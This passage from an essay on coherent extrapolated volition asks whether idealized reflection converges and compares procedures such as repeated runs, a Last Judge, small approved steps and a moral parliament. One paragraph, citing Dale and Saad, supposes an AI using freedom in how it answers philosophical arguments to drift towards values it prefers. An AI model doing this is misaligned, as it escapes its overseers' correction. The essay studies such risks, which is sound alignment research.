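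The volunteers would need to describe themselves in detail, answer some questions that the researchers withhold from the model, repeat some answers a week or two later, and spend enough time on each topic to reflect properly. The researchers would have to ask again after several months, since the persuasion experiments suggest that a first reaction can mostly disappear. They would also have to guard the data, because a system that could predict how someone responds to each order could test a thousand conversations on the copy and use the most effective one on the person.

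Such a study could test predictions over a few months, but not predictions about Fred after fifty years in a library or after he has become much more intelligent. If reflection magnifies small differences, a model could pass every test over a few months and still end up very unlike the person it was meant to simulate.

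## Whether reflection would converge

Any view about where Fred would end up after fifty years in a library has to rest on argument and indirect evidence. Most of the argument is about whether different people would come to agree, but a stable extrapolation of Fred requires less than that. If everybody would reach the same values, so would every version of Fred, whatever his mood or the order in which he read his books. But Fred might reach the same values on every path even if his neighbour reliably reached different ones. Reasons to expect people to agree are therefore also reasons to expect Fred's extrapolation to be stable, while reasons to doubt that people would agree have less bearing on him.

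### Reasons that apply to everyone

The philosopher Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that the idea of a reason for action presupposes convergence. On his analysis, Fred has a reason to do something if a fully rational Fred would want the actual Fred to do it. A fully rational person has every relevant true belief, has no false beliefs, and deliberates well, which includes looking for the most coherent and unified set of desires.

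Suppose Fred says there is a reason to save a drowning stranger and Steve says there is none. Smith thinks they contradict each other rather than just describing two different psychologies. If both are talking about what fully rational people would want, they can contradict each other only if all fully rational people would want the same thing.

This doesn't prove that people would converge. Smith accepts that they might not, in which case there are no reasons of the kind he describes. He is optimistic partly because argument has helped to settle disputes that once looked hopeless, such as the one over slavery. He also thinks some remaining disputes may persist because people defer to an authority instead of thinking freely.

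Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill, is more sceptical about this history. The paper is about how the future might go after very advanced AI arrives. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people who grew up with modern values will naturally see the road to those values as progress. They also suggest other explanations for the trend, such as the economic success of liberal societies or pressure to conform. In 1890, for example, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy after the US government had pressed the church to end it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, but moral argument is an unlikely explanation for the change.

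Smith's standard also doesn't guarantee a single answer. Giovanni can make his three beliefs consistent by giving up any one of them, and it isn't obvious that one of the remaining pairs is more unified than the others. Smith needs the demand for unity to lead everyone to the same pair.

### Disagreements that rest on mistakes

A more modest case for convergence starts from disagreements about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and better information would then lead them to agree.

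In a 2022 online discussion, Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said he didn't expect the extrapolated volitions of a Catholic and of someone who cares only about pleasure to differ the way their ideal worlds do now. He thinks Catholicism is false and that a person has to avoid some fairly simple true thoughts to go on believing it. He expected people to agree after reflection on questions such as slavery. They might still disagree about chocolate and vanilla ice cream, but each person can have the flavor they like.

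A Catholic would dispute the premise, but could use the same argument to predict that everyone will end up Catholic. It is harder to say what happens to the values that somebody acquired along with a false belief. This question came up in the comments on the post *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026), which argues that most people, including most dictators, would want a world full of flourishing beings if they were free of the pressures of holding power.

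One commenter gave the example of religious zealots who want sinners to suffer in hell. If they want this only because they think God does, they should stop wanting it when they stop believing in God. But the suffering of sinners may have become part of how they picture a just world, in which case the wish could outlast the belief. The post's author replied that very few people with intact minds would choose to keep important false beliefs. That seems right, but it doesn't address zealots who still want sinners to suffer after they stop believing in God.

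The order in which people learn facts could easily affect the values they reach on reflection. Two people may end up knowing the same facts about God, but the one who lost their faith at ten may never have formed a religious picture of justice, while the one who lost it at sixty has lived with that picture for decades.

Commenters had a similar exchange about tastes under a reply to that post, *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*. One imagined a person who dislikes beer. If they keep drinking it, they may come to enjoy it and be glad they persisted, but if they never do, they won't miss it. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on the person's history. Another commenter answered that arbitrary tastes tend to disappear with further experience. After his first prescribed opioid, he couldn't stop thinking about it for a month, but when he took one again much later,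 he didn't even enjoy it. Some pleasures may work this way, but many people like beer all their lives, and many others never start to like it.

### Hearing every argument

One might hope that the effects of such accidents would disappear if reflection went on long enough, because two versions of Fred who met the arguments in different orders would eventually both have heard all of them.

Giovanni's case shows why that isn't enough, because the same three points lead him to different conclusions in different orders.

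Of the two commenters who disagreed about beer, the first said that people interpret later information in the light of earlier information. The second said that this happens only when people fail to go back and reinterpret the earlier information too, and that Bayesian reasoning doesn't justify that failure. The second commenter is right about ordinary facts, at least for someone with unlimited patience. Values are more complicated because Fred has to reconsider the first book using values that it helped to form. Going back helps only if the books didn't change how he resolves conflicts.

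There is a further difficulty if the supply of arguments never runs out. Suppose argument number *n* changes Fred's support for some value by 1/*n*, upwards if *n* is odd and downwards if it is even. If he hears them in numerical order, the total change approaches about 0.69:

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − 1/6 + …

Now suppose he hears two arguments against the value after each one in favour:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …

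Every argument still comes up exactly once, but the total approaches about 0.35. Bernhard Riemann showed in the nineteenth century that rearranging a series like this can produce any total. The order would not affect the sum of a finite list, but because this list is endless, the second Fred never catches up on the arguments in favour and has always heard about twice as many against.

The effect disappears if later arguments weaken quickly enough. If their strengths were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, every order would give the same total. So we can hope that long reflection removes accidents only if each argument has the same force whenever Fred hears it, and either few arguments are important or new ones soon add very little.

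### Coherent people with different values

Carlsmith makes the Humean point that full information can leave conflicts between values unresolved. This also applies between people, who may learn all the same facts and still want different things. In one example from discussions of CEV, a person who likes "heat" in food learns that the heat of chilli and the heat of soup are different things. They could then value either one, both or neither, and the facts about chilli and soup don't determine which.

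The philosopher Sharon Street develops this view with what she calls ideally coherent eccentrics. One example in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) is Allan Gibbard's Caligula, who wants above all to make others suffer. He has all the facts, and his values fit together perfectly. Street argues that he is making no mistake, because a person's reasons depend on what follows from their own values. If she is right, two people who begin with different enough values can both reason perfectly and never agree.

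Smith replies to cases like this with the example of a successful criminal who thinks he has good reason to get rich no matter how much it harms other people, and who keeps that opinion although nearly everyone else rejects it. Smith accuses him of intellectual arrogance, because a humbler person would treat the disagreement as a sign that he was mistaken.

Whether the reply works depends on what the criminal and his critics disagree about. If there is a common truth about reasons, everyone else's opinion is evidence about it. But Caligula could know exactly what other people value and not share their values. He would then have no more reason to be humble than someone who dislikes coriander and learns that most people love it.

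Street's argument shows that coherence doesn't guarantee agreement, but it doesn't show how often real people would disagree. She stresses how unlike any human being an ideally coherent Caligula would be. Two versions of Fred begin with almost the same values, so they would diverge only if something magnified the difference between them. When a reader asked Carlsmith about convergence, he called it an empirical question and guessed, without giving evidence, that there would be "a fair amount of sensitivity to initial conditions" in individual deliberators. The experiments on order and mood are too short to confirm or refute his guess.

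### A hundred miles of reflection

Moorhouse and MacAskill think people's present agreement is poor evidence of what they would want after reflection. Nearly everyone now values health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any goal. Once people have plenty of both and can pursue their final goals directly, they may want very different things. Someone who cares only about pleasure might aim for undifferentiated bliss, in which a person hardly has preferences any more. Someone who thinks a good life consists in satisfying one's preferences would see that as a disaster.

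Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to a walk. Two people who start at the same spot and walk in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. If their directions differ by one degree, they are about 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and about 1.7 miles apart after a hundred miles.

The gap grows much more slowly here than in the butterfly effect, where it would keep doubling. The picture also assumes that nothing draws the walkers back together. Walkers in a valley might set out in different directions and still meet at the river. Someone who expects convergence thinks that something like the valley would bring different paths of reflection together.

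In their main argument, Moorhouse and MacAskill look for a reason to expect people's views to converge. If there are objective moral truths, these might draw people together, but the truth could well seem so strange that people would avoid learning it, or would learn it and not act on it. If there are none, they see little to make people agree on what they call the "free parameters" of ethics. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. Other people would have to decide how to weigh happiness against knowledge or beauty. People would also have to make choices about the method of reflection itself, such as how much weight to give to simplicity.

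Suppose two people have a 90% chance of agreeing on each of twenty independent questions. On average they would agree on eighteen, but they would have only about a 12% chance of agreeing on all twenty. Whether that counts as convergence depends on what the agreement will be used for.

The two writers ask whether people would agree closely enough to bring about a future that achieves most of its potential value. This is a very demanding standard, and they argue in a companion essay that only a narrow range of futures would achieve that much. In a summary of the work, Will MacAskill calls widespread convergence on the right values, with the motivation to act on them, "pretty unlikely". His best guess is that, if humanity survives, the future will achieve 5–10% of its potential value. That figure also reflects the chances of compromise and of other things going right or wrong, so it isn't an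 estimate of how likely people are to agree.

Many people expect humans to converge with each other but not with aliens or AI systems, a middle position that Moorhouse and MacAskill find hard to defend. They think shared human preferences are too vague to settle so many detailed questions. If humans did agree on all of them, the cause would probably be something about the world itself, which should influence other minds too. This argument is persuasive if convergence requires nearly exact agreement. If people only need to agree that a world of flourishing beings is better than an empty one, their common biology could be enough to produce that agreement.

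In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, where Moorhouse took questions about the essays, one reader accepted that the best futures are a narrow target but doubted that anyone should aim for them. Because the essays' analysis implies that people will probably miss, the reader suggested that it might be better to improve society's ability to move from wherever it is to somewhere better. Answering someone else, Moorhouse warned against thinking of a future far short of the best as barren, because it could have a tiny fraction of the possible value and still be wildly better than today's world.

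### What deliberative polls can tell us

The nearest thing to an experiment on shared reflection is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. A random sample of citizens answer questions about policy and read balanced briefing material. They discuss it in small groups with a moderator, usually over a weekend, and meet together to question experts. Then they answer the same questions again. Because many groups get the same material, researchers can check whether their opinions move in the same direction.

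In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, James Fishkin and Kyu Hahn studied the small groups from about twenty of these polls to see whether discussion distorts opinion, for example by pushing each group further towards the side it already favoured. They found no strong or regular tendency of this kind. If anything, groups became slightly more moderate.

The polls slightly favor convergence because they don't show the pattern expected from the earlier model with two stable endpoints. In that model, a group that leaned slightly one way would lean further after each discussion, and groups on opposite sides would separate.

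These results don't show that the groups reached the same place either. Imagine two groups that both start at 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. One moves up to 0.65 and the other down to 0.45. On average they have not moved towards either extreme, but they finish 0.20 apart. The slight moderation could also be partly an illusion. Some groups will look extreme on the first questionnaire just because a few members gave unusual answers that day, and they will look more moderate the next time even if nobody has changed their mind.

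The polls have other weaknesses as a test of long reflection. They last only days and cover policies rather than basic values. The groups aren't fully independent, since they all hear the same experts. The polls also don't compare the effects of presenting the same arguments in different orders, so they could miss Giovanni's problem even if it were severe.

### Acting without full agreement

Yudkowsky never claimed that extrapolation would produce a single answer. In a 2008 comment, he explained that "coherent" in CEV means that the AI should act only on the parts of an extrapolated volition that turn out to be coherent. Where reflection could settle at several points, the AI should keep acceptable options open and not choose between them itself.

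This removes the need for convergence on everything, but some choices can't be postponed without risking serious harm. Suppose half the versions of Fred conclude that the suffering of farm animals is a catastrophe, and the other half that it hardly matters. Leaving the farms running until the question is settled preserves Fred's options, but if the first half are right about his values, it lets a catastrophe continue in the meantime.

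Carlsmith suggests something similar for one person in *On the limits of idealized values*. His possible idealised selves may disagree about a great deal, but he doubts that many of them would want to fill the universe with helium or eat as many bricks as they could. Torturing cats would be a mistake for him if none of his plausible idealised selves favoured it. He might also prefer the world any of them would create to the one he would create without further thought. If so, he could sensibly defer to them as a group without knowing which is the "real" one.

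He also thinks that philosophers can be too fussy about indeterminacy. Some people are bald, even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs make a person bald. Similarly, people who can't agree on the best voting rule may still all reject a rule under which everyone loses horribly.

This is probably the most useful thing an extrapolator could get from divergent results, but it depends on which selves count as plausible. To exclude a brick-eater produced by rewiring his brain, Carlsmith has to rule out some procedures beforehand, and a slightly different list of permitted procedures might add or remove a self who breaks the consensus. The choice of list hardly matters for bricks, since any sensible list would give the same result, but it could matter a lot for animals.

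Where people disagree, they can also trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is the most likely way to reach a very good future. If one group wanted a pleasant human civilisation and another wanted as much happiness as possible, the first could have the Milky Way and the second all the other galaxies within reach. Both would get nearly everything they wanted. Trade works less well when both sides want everything, or when they care about the same thing in incompatible ways, like two groups who worship different gods. It could also go badly wrong if groups won concessions by threatening to create things others find horrible.

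The different versions of Fred can't trade with each other, because at most one of them will ever exist. A system could work out what bargain they would strike, but somebody would have to choose the bargaining rules.

### Choosing an ideal

Even if reflection converged, the shared conclusion might not be one worth reaching. Carlsmith imagines machines that produce intense bliss, and people who come to think, after spending time in them, that nothing else is as good. If everyone who tried the machines reached this conclusion, it could be because they had learned how good the experience is, or because the machines send an unusually strong reward signal to the brain. He also wonders whether some idea might take over every version of him that sets out to learn everything, however hard they tried to avoid it. Those versions would then all agree, but he might still have no reason to want to believe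 what they do.

A friend of Carlsmith's was upset that his idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend would be free to reject that self, because what a person would become under certain conditions is one more fact about the world, and they can decide how to respond to it.

Carlsmith draws on Ruth Chang's distinction between passive and active views of ethics. On a passive view, a person is always trying to match some standard, even if the standard is their own idealised self. Carlsmith thinks this can go in a circle. Suppose that what someone should do is whatever they would do with full information, and that they now have it. What they should do depends on what they would do, but they would do whatever they should, so at some point they just have to choose.

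Carlsmith treats his possible selves as advisers. He sometimes imagines a ghostly copy of himself who can travel anywhere in space and time, and he would trust it a good deal because it isn't much cleverer than he is. If the ghost founded a civilisation of ghosts that kept changing for ages, he would still wish them well but gradually stop feeling bound by their opinions. He admits that very similar ghosts might found civilisations with quite different values. That is a serious problem if one of them has to define what is good for him, but much less of one if he only wants advice.

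He doesn't claim to have worked this out, and he has no full account of how such a choice could avoid being arbitrary. The idea is also hard to turn into instructions for an AI system. If Fred has to create part of his ideal by choosing it, a system that extrapolates him without asking either leaves that part out or has a simulated Fred choose in his place. The system could instead describe several possible selves to the real Fred and let him decide, but his decision might depend on which one it described first.

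## Procedures for detecting and limiting instability

A system could describe Fred's possible selves to simulated copies of him in different orders, then compare the copies' choices to see whether the order affects them. It could test a whole extrapolation the same way. It would then need a policy for when the results disagree.

### Running the extrapolation many times

In 2004, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody could simulate people perfectly, and spoke of "figuring it both ways and computing the spread". To do this, a system would run the extrapolation many times, varying the person's mood, the starting day and the order of the arguments, and record where each run ended.

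Suppose a system extrapolates Fred's preferences 1,000 times to find which world he would think best. He prefers a world of quiet villages in 620 runs, a world of great cities in 300 and a nearly empty wilderness in 80. In 990 runs, he rejects a world where a single ruler makes every decision. If the runs are independent, chance could move the share for villages by only about three percentage points either way. The system therefore shouldn't report that Fred wants villages, but it seems to have good evidence that he doesn't want the ruler.

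Both findings depend on which variations the system tried and how it weighted them. For example, half the runs might have begun with a philosophy book and half with a novel.

| First book | Villages | Cities | Wilderness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy (500 runs) | 430 | 50 | 20 |
| Novel (500 runs) | 190 | 250 | 60 |

With equal weights, villages win easily. But if the real Fred picks up a novel nine times out of ten, the system might weight the runs to match his habits, and cities would then lead 46% to 43%. More runs wouldn't show which weighting is right, because the disagreement is about how much each version of Fred should count.

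The near-unanimous rejection of the ruler could be misleading too. Perhaps all ten runs that accept the ruler come from the 20 that started the day after a burglary. In that case, half of the runs that start with Fred frightened accept the ruler, and the overall rejection rate is 99% only because the system sampled few such days. Fred might dismiss his fear that day as incidental, or he might think the burglary taught him what insecurity is like.

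Varying everything at once shows how much the results differ but not why. To find order dependence, the system should start from exactly the same Fred and change only the order of the arguments. To find a butterfly effect, it should keep the order fixed, make a tiny change at the start and measure the gap between the changed and unchanged runs over time. If the gap shrinks, reflection is correcting the disturbance. If it grows and the runs settle in different places, there are several stable endpoints. If it grows and the runs never settle, the process may be chaotic.

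Agreement between runs can also come from the procedure itself. One commenter on Armstrong's post suggested counting the "attractors", the endpoints that many starting points lead to. If there are few, the commenter said, the procedure determines the outcome more than the person's initial values do. Another replied that having few endpoints needn't be a flaw, since many good searches have few acceptable answers. Running very different people through the same procedure would help a little, but if Fred and a sadist both ended up wanting villages, the count alone wouldn't show whether the procedure had found something they share or imposed it on both.

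The runs may also be morally problematic, because a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be a person, a possibility Yudkowsky considered. A thousand runs of fifty years would then contain 50,000 years of experience, including the fear after the burglaries. Requiring that the simulations not be conscious would avoid this, but he worried that the requirement might limit their accuracy or bias them, for example about which simulations are conscious.

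### Caution when the runs disagree

Yudkowsky proposed that a system should need much more certainty to act on a "yes" than on a "no". Spread, muddle and distance would weaken the influence of any extrapolated wish, but would weaken "do this" faster than "don't do that". He imagined an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive today can understand. He thought this might be a poor reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but was probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

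An order to eat cheesecake could be reworded as a ban, as in "don't let anyone live without cheesecake". Yudkowsky's rules deal with this by basing the agreement a wish needs on how much of the future it would rule out. Preventing a narrow range of futures takes little agreement, while steering humanity into one takes a lot. The ban on life without cheesecake would rule out most possible futures, so it should need about as much agreement as the order.

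He gave no numbers, but an example with invented ones shows how such a rule might work for Fred. Suppose the system brings about a future only if 95% of the runs end in favour of it, and rules one out if 20% end against it. It would then rule out the single ruler and build none of the other three worlds, though all three would remain possible.

This works less well if the runs also object to each other's favourites. Suppose every run that prefers cities objects to villages and vice versa, while none objects to the wilderness. The 20% rule then removes villages and cities and leaves only the wilderness, which just 8% of the runs preferred. Easy vetoes can narrow Fred's options more than he would want, so the system also needs a limit on how much the vetoes can rule out in total.

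Waiting also has drawbacks. Farm animals, for example, would keep suffering in the meantime, and their suffering might turn out to matter a great deal to Fred. But a mistake that can be corrected later is usually better than a permanent one, so CEV's rule of leaving options open is a sensible default.

He proposed a stricter rule for a young AI. When spread and muddle become too high, it should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way rather than guess, so that any failure is visible and safe. He accepted that spread might be too great for anyone to speak of what humanity "wanted" at all, even for emergencies.

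The stopping rule depends on the system detecting the spread in answers. A single run of the extrapolation, with one reading list and one random seed, would produce one clear answer and would not trigger the rule. The rule therefore needs something like the 1,000 runs, and it can respond only to instability that those runs reveal.

Yudkowsky removed the rules about coherence and influence from the core proposal within two days. He had been treating CEV both as a way to ask people what they wanted and as a pleasant world for them to live in, and these purposes called for different designs. Requiring broad agreement for large changes might suit people living in that world, but it would also make the programmers' first version harder to replace. If replacing it took 90% agreement and only 80% of people wanted something better, the programmers' version would remain in force.

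A rule that makes change difficult protects a good starting point from accidents, but it makes a bad one harder to correct. Yudkowsky also regarded extra rules of this kind as guesses that made the system more complex and more likely to contain errors.

### The Last Judge

A person could check the predicted outcome before the system acts on it. Yudkowsky called this person the Last Judge. The programmers would choose someone tolerant and broad-minded, who would look at the outcome and return a single bit, 1 for "go ahead" or 0 for "stop". The judge could therefore block the outcome but not change it.

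The Last Judge might reject a good future because it is unfamiliar. Yudkowsky imagined showing Americans of 1800 the America of 2000. The end of slavery would horrify some of them, and interracial marriage would disgust even most abolitionists. He was sure that humanity's future, however good, would contain something that would horrify people today. He left open whether a Last Judge would be necessary, and thought the answer should come from a better theory of safe AI.

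For extrapolation, the judge is more useful against terrible outcomes than against unstable ones. Suppose one order of books leads to villages and another to cities, and the judge would approve either. The judge then approves whichever outcome the system reaches, so the order of the books still determines the future. To notice the instability, the judge would have to see the outcomes of several runs. The judge's own decision could also vary from day to day, at least in borderline cases.

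### Small steps that each self approves

Judging a small change may be easier than judging a distant future. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has suggested idealising a person in small steps, with each improved self approving the next. For example, Fred might first choose to be well rested, and the rested Fred might then choose to spend a year studying. Each Fred is similar enough to the next to understand him, and the next is hopefully a slightly better judge of what to do. Christiano expects the simple version of this procedure to help less once the first few steps have fixed the most obvious problems, because the remaining questions about how to improve are hard.

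Paul Christiano's earlier proposal, *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), puts much more of the reflection into a single definition, which tries to specify an AI's goal exactly. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for setting an AI's goal by describing a process that would work it out, instead of listing what is valuable. Christiano didn't think his version adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, but as far as he knew, it was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

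*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarises the proposal in two steps. Someone writes down a mathematical model of one human brain, then specifies an environment in which that brain would spend centuries thinking about what is good. The AI's goal is whatever utility function (a rule that gives every possible outcome a value) the brain comes up with. This function is well defined even if nobody calculates it, just as the number of primes below 2^(2^100) is well defined although nobody can compute it exactly. The hope is that the AI could estimate this function well enough to act on it.

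A precise definition can still be unstable. If the brain model, the environment and any random seed are fixed, the calculation has a single result. But scanning the brain on Tuesday instead of Monday, or leaving a different book in the environment, produces another precise definition, which may have a different result. An AI that followed only the first definition would not detect this variation. Precision makes it possible, in principle, to change one such detail, keep everything else the same and compare the results.

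Small approved steps leave more room for correction than one long reflection, but they can still lead far away. Suppose each step keeps 99% of the weight Fred gives to friendship, and he regards a loss of 1% as acceptable. After 100 steps, the remaining share is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Fred has lost nearly two thirds of his concern for friendship, although no self lost more than 1% of what he had. Comparing each self with the original Fred would reveal the drift much earlier. If the system stopped once the weight he gives friendship fell below 90% of the original, it would stop at the eleventh step.

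Steady losses are more dangerous than random changes of the same size. If each step were equally likely to raise or lower the weight by 1%, the changes would partly cancel out, and the total change after 100 steps would typically be about 10%. So the system should check both the size of each change and whether the changes share a direction.

The model with two stable endpoints shows another weakness. Each step in it changes Fred's weight by less than 0.1, so a rule that limited each step to 0.1 would approve both the path from 0.49 to 0 and the path from 0.51 to 1. The two Freds would still end up at opposite endpoints, and the approval at each step may reassure both of them that nothing has gone wrong.

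Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, describe a similar danger for AI systems that respond to philosophical arguments. They study "evolutionary debunking arguments", which claim that evolution gave people some of their values for reasons unrelated to moral truth, so people should trust those values less. An AI might respond acceptably to any one of these arguments and still end up with dangerous values after a sequence of them. If it has some freedom in how it responds each time, it could use that freedom to move towards values it prefers, just as a self that chooses its own next improvement could.

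### Staying close to the starting values

Armstrong imagined a chain of increasingly altruistic future selves that ended with one who destroyed all life, and he wanted his initial values to prevail in any large conflict with later ones. In 2019 he proposed a research agenda for combining a person's existing preferences, including preferences about their own preferences, into a single utility function. A synthesis that stays close to what someone already wants leaves less time for the effects of accidents to grow than centuries of reflection would.

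A simple way to stay close is to average the starting weight with the extrapolated one. If the start gets 80% of the influence, then

final weight = 0.8 × starting weight + 0.2 × extrapolated weight

Suppose two versions of Fred start at 0.49 and 0.51 and would reach 0 and 1 after reflection. Averaging gives them final weights of 0.39 and 0.61. The gap of 0.22 is much larger than the original 0.02, but much smaller than the gap of 1 that reflection alone would produce. Averaging also limits changes that might be improvements. If every run from a start of 0.5 agreed on 1, the final weight would be only 0.6.

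Armstrong's wording suggests a different rule, which uses the initial values only when the conflict is large, so it needs a threshold. Suppose the system accepts any change up to 0.3 and reverses any larger one. If Fred starts at 0.5 and reaches 0.79, he keeps his new view, but if he reaches 0.81, he returns to 0.5. The safeguard turns a difference of 0.02 into one of 0.29, creating the kind of sensitivity it was supposed to prevent. Stopping the change at 0.8 instead of cancelling it would avoid this jump.

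The procedure also needs to specify when the starting values are measured. Fred's values the day after the burglary might differ from his values on an ordinary morning, and staying close to one day's values preserves whatever influenced him that day. An average over several weeks would be a better starting point, although it wouldn't remove influences that lasted the whole period, such as a long depression.

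One commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that an AI should treat any change to a person's values as an action with predictable consequences. It would predict all the later changes and refuse the first one if the person's current self would object to the result. The main objection is that this blocks moral growth. The commenter pointed out that a profoundly racist person would never come to accept less racist values, even if these resulted from better information and fewer biases.

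As a compromise, the commenter proposed capping the number of steps at two or three and letting the extrapolated person change the cap later. This allows some growth and prevents a long unsupervised chain. But a cap on the number of steps is only useful with a limit on their size, since one step could be a week of reading or a complete rebuilding of the brain. And if the person after three steps can always allow three more, the cap only slows the process down.

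Another commenter suggested simulating an argument between the original self, Armstrong 1, and the distant extrapolated self, Armstrong 7. If Armstrong 7 convinced Armstrong 1, the result would stand. Otherwise, the extrapolation would go only as far as a self who could convince him. This keeps a link to the starting values without requiring Armstrong 1 to like the result before he hears the case for it.

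Others in the discussion asked how the AI would tell persuasion from hypnosis or brainwashing. The proposer ruled out any method that the other self would consider unfair if they knew all the facts. A critic answered that deciding which facts are morally relevant is a large part of what CEV is supposed to do. The critic also thought that even a channel that carried only "if-then" statements with probabilities might not be safe, and that it might not convince many racists.

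Limiting some kinds of change more than others would partly answer the growth objection. When new information corrects a factual belief, as it does with Fred's boxes, the system could let any preference that depended on that belief change freely. It could put tighter limits on changes in what Fred wants for its own sake. This would help the racist whose values rest on false claims about other people, but not one whose contempt survived the correction. It would also sometimes be hard to tell which part of a change came from the facts.

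### Showing the person several orderings

If a person's conclusions depend on the order in which they consider things, the system could show them where different orders lead. Giovanni, who rejects whichever of his three inconsistent beliefs he considers last, could compare the three conclusions he might reach and say which he finds least bad.

This shows him something no single run did, which is that he kept some beliefs only because he considered them earlier. He may not count that as a reason to keep them. He might give up the belief he is least sure of, or he might see that he has no settled view and ask the system not to rely on any of the three conclusions.

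The system can test whether his new judgement is stable by changing the order in which it describes the results. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 simulated Giovannis decide that the cases are not alike, and the share is about the same whichever conclusion they see first. Then the comparison has removed most of the order dependence. If each copy instead favours the first conclusion it sees, the new judgement also depends on order.

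Someone could show Giovanni these second-level results too and ask again. This may work once or twice, but people probably don't have many layers of opinion about how to form opinions. Eventually he would have to choose without a further standard, or the system would have to treat him as having no definite answer.

With more arguments, the system can't show every order. Twenty arguments have more than two billion billion orders, so it would have to group similar results and show examples. How it groups and describes them could influence him. He might also follow the majority if the system told him how often each result occurred, as Music Lab's visitors did when they saw download counts. It would be better to hide those numbers until he had judged the conclusions.

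The method also requires Giovanni to understand the conclusions. He can compare opinions about suits and drowning children, but a short description of two far more intelligent versions of himself might leave out whatever made their values attractive. Showing him the results of intermediate stages would help, though his judgement of each stage could then influence how he saw the next.

### A parliament of possible selves

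A system could let the different people Fred might become vote, instead of asking one of them to choose between the others. This would be a moral parliament like the one Bob tried to set up in *On the limits of idealized values*, except that its members would all be possible versions of Fred.

Dale and Saad propose a related design, a parliament whose members are AI systems with different ways of thinking. Designers could vary their structure, training data or instructions. The members could only vote, and the parliament would act only with a high level of agreement. They reason that an argument that corrupts one member will probably not persuade another, so a bad argument leads to inaction, which people can correct later. They think it is safer for such a system to change its values too little than too much.

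They suggest a test with three copies of the language model GPT-4. One would act as a utilitarian, one as a deontologist, who believes in moral duties that good consequences can't always override, and one as a defender of common-sense morality. The researchers would give the copies made-up evidence that the belief that premature death is bad evolved for reasons unrelated to moral truth. The copies would then vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is hypothetical. If killing required unanimity, one vote against it would be enough to pass the test.

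This protection depends on the members making different mistakes. If each of three members has a 10% chance of wrongly approving an act, and the mistakes are independent, all three will approve it 0.1% of the time. If they share a flaw, all three could approve it 10% of the time. Versions of Fred have the same starting values and come from the same simulator, so they may share many flaws. A high threshold also blocks good proposals. If each of ten independent members has a 90% chance of supporting a good proposal, it will pass a unanimous vote only about 35% of the time.

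The voting rule also determines how much power each version of Fred has. Suppose the parliament distributes its 100 seats according to the 1,000 runs, giving 62 to villages, 30 to cities and 8 to wilderness. With a simple majority rule, the village members win every vote. With a two-thirds rule, they need support from either of the other groups, so the wilderness members have as much bargaining power as the city members, who have nearly four times as many seats. With a three-quarters rule, the village and city members must agree to pass anything, and the wilderness members have no power.

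Even equal members can reach results that depend on order. Suppose three selves rank the futures as follows:

- The first prefers villages to cities and cities to wilderness.
- The second prefers cities to wilderness and wilderness to villages.
- The third prefers wilderness to villages and villages to cities.

Villages beat cities, cities beat wilderness and wilderness beats villages, each by two votes to one. If the parliament votes on two of these futures and then votes between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the outcome.

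Other voting rules avoid this problem but have their own drawbacks. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley points to several impossibility theorems that ethicists have proved about decisions involving independent objectives that can't be reduced to one another. He sees these difficulties as a reason not to give a very capable AI a utility function. They are also a reason not to expect a voting rule that every version of Fred would find fair.

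The designers must also decide whether members can talk to each other. Dale and Saad say that debate could make decisions easier for human overseers to understand, but could also lead to groupthink, collusion or one member gaining too much influence. They suggest that a parliament could have two chambers, one that debates and one whose members decide independently. Debate would also let Fred's selves influence each other, and this kind of influence made the Music Lab worlds diverge. A designer could hold the same debate several times with different opening speakers and check whether the vote changes.

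### What each remedy can address

Order dependence, several stable endpoints and chaos need different remedies. The table compares what each procedure could do about them, assuming the simulations are accurate.

| Remedy | Order dependence | Several stable endpoints | Chaos | What people still have to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many runs | Detects it by changing only the order | Finds the endpoints it samples | Detects it, but can't predict one person's path | Variations and weights |
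| Caution under spread | Limits harm from acting on one order | Keeps several endpoints available | Stops the system acting on a guess | Thresholds and what counts as inaction |
| Last Judge | Detects it only if the judge sees several results | May block a terrible endpoint | May block a terrible result | The judge and what the judge sees |
| Small approved steps | Little help | May approve every step towards either endpoint | Little help | Size of steps and standard of approval |
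| Staying near the start | Limits how far results can differ | Can prevent a move to a distant endpoint | Limits the range, but not movement within it | Starting date and permitted distance |
| Showing several orderings | Can remove it if the person's judgement is stable | Helps if the person can compare the endpoints | Little help, because no result is final | Which results to show and how |
| Moral parliament | Can combine results from different orders | Can find a compromise | Little help if members keep changing their views | Members, seats and voting rules |

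It makes sense to start by running the extrapolation many times, because the results show which problem the system faces. If order is the main source of disagreement, Fred can look at the results of several orderings. If he can't choose between several stable endpoints, a parliament could look for a compromise while the system keeps his options open. If his reflection is chaotic, longer reflection and more votes won't produce a definite answer, so staying near his present values may be the best the system can do.
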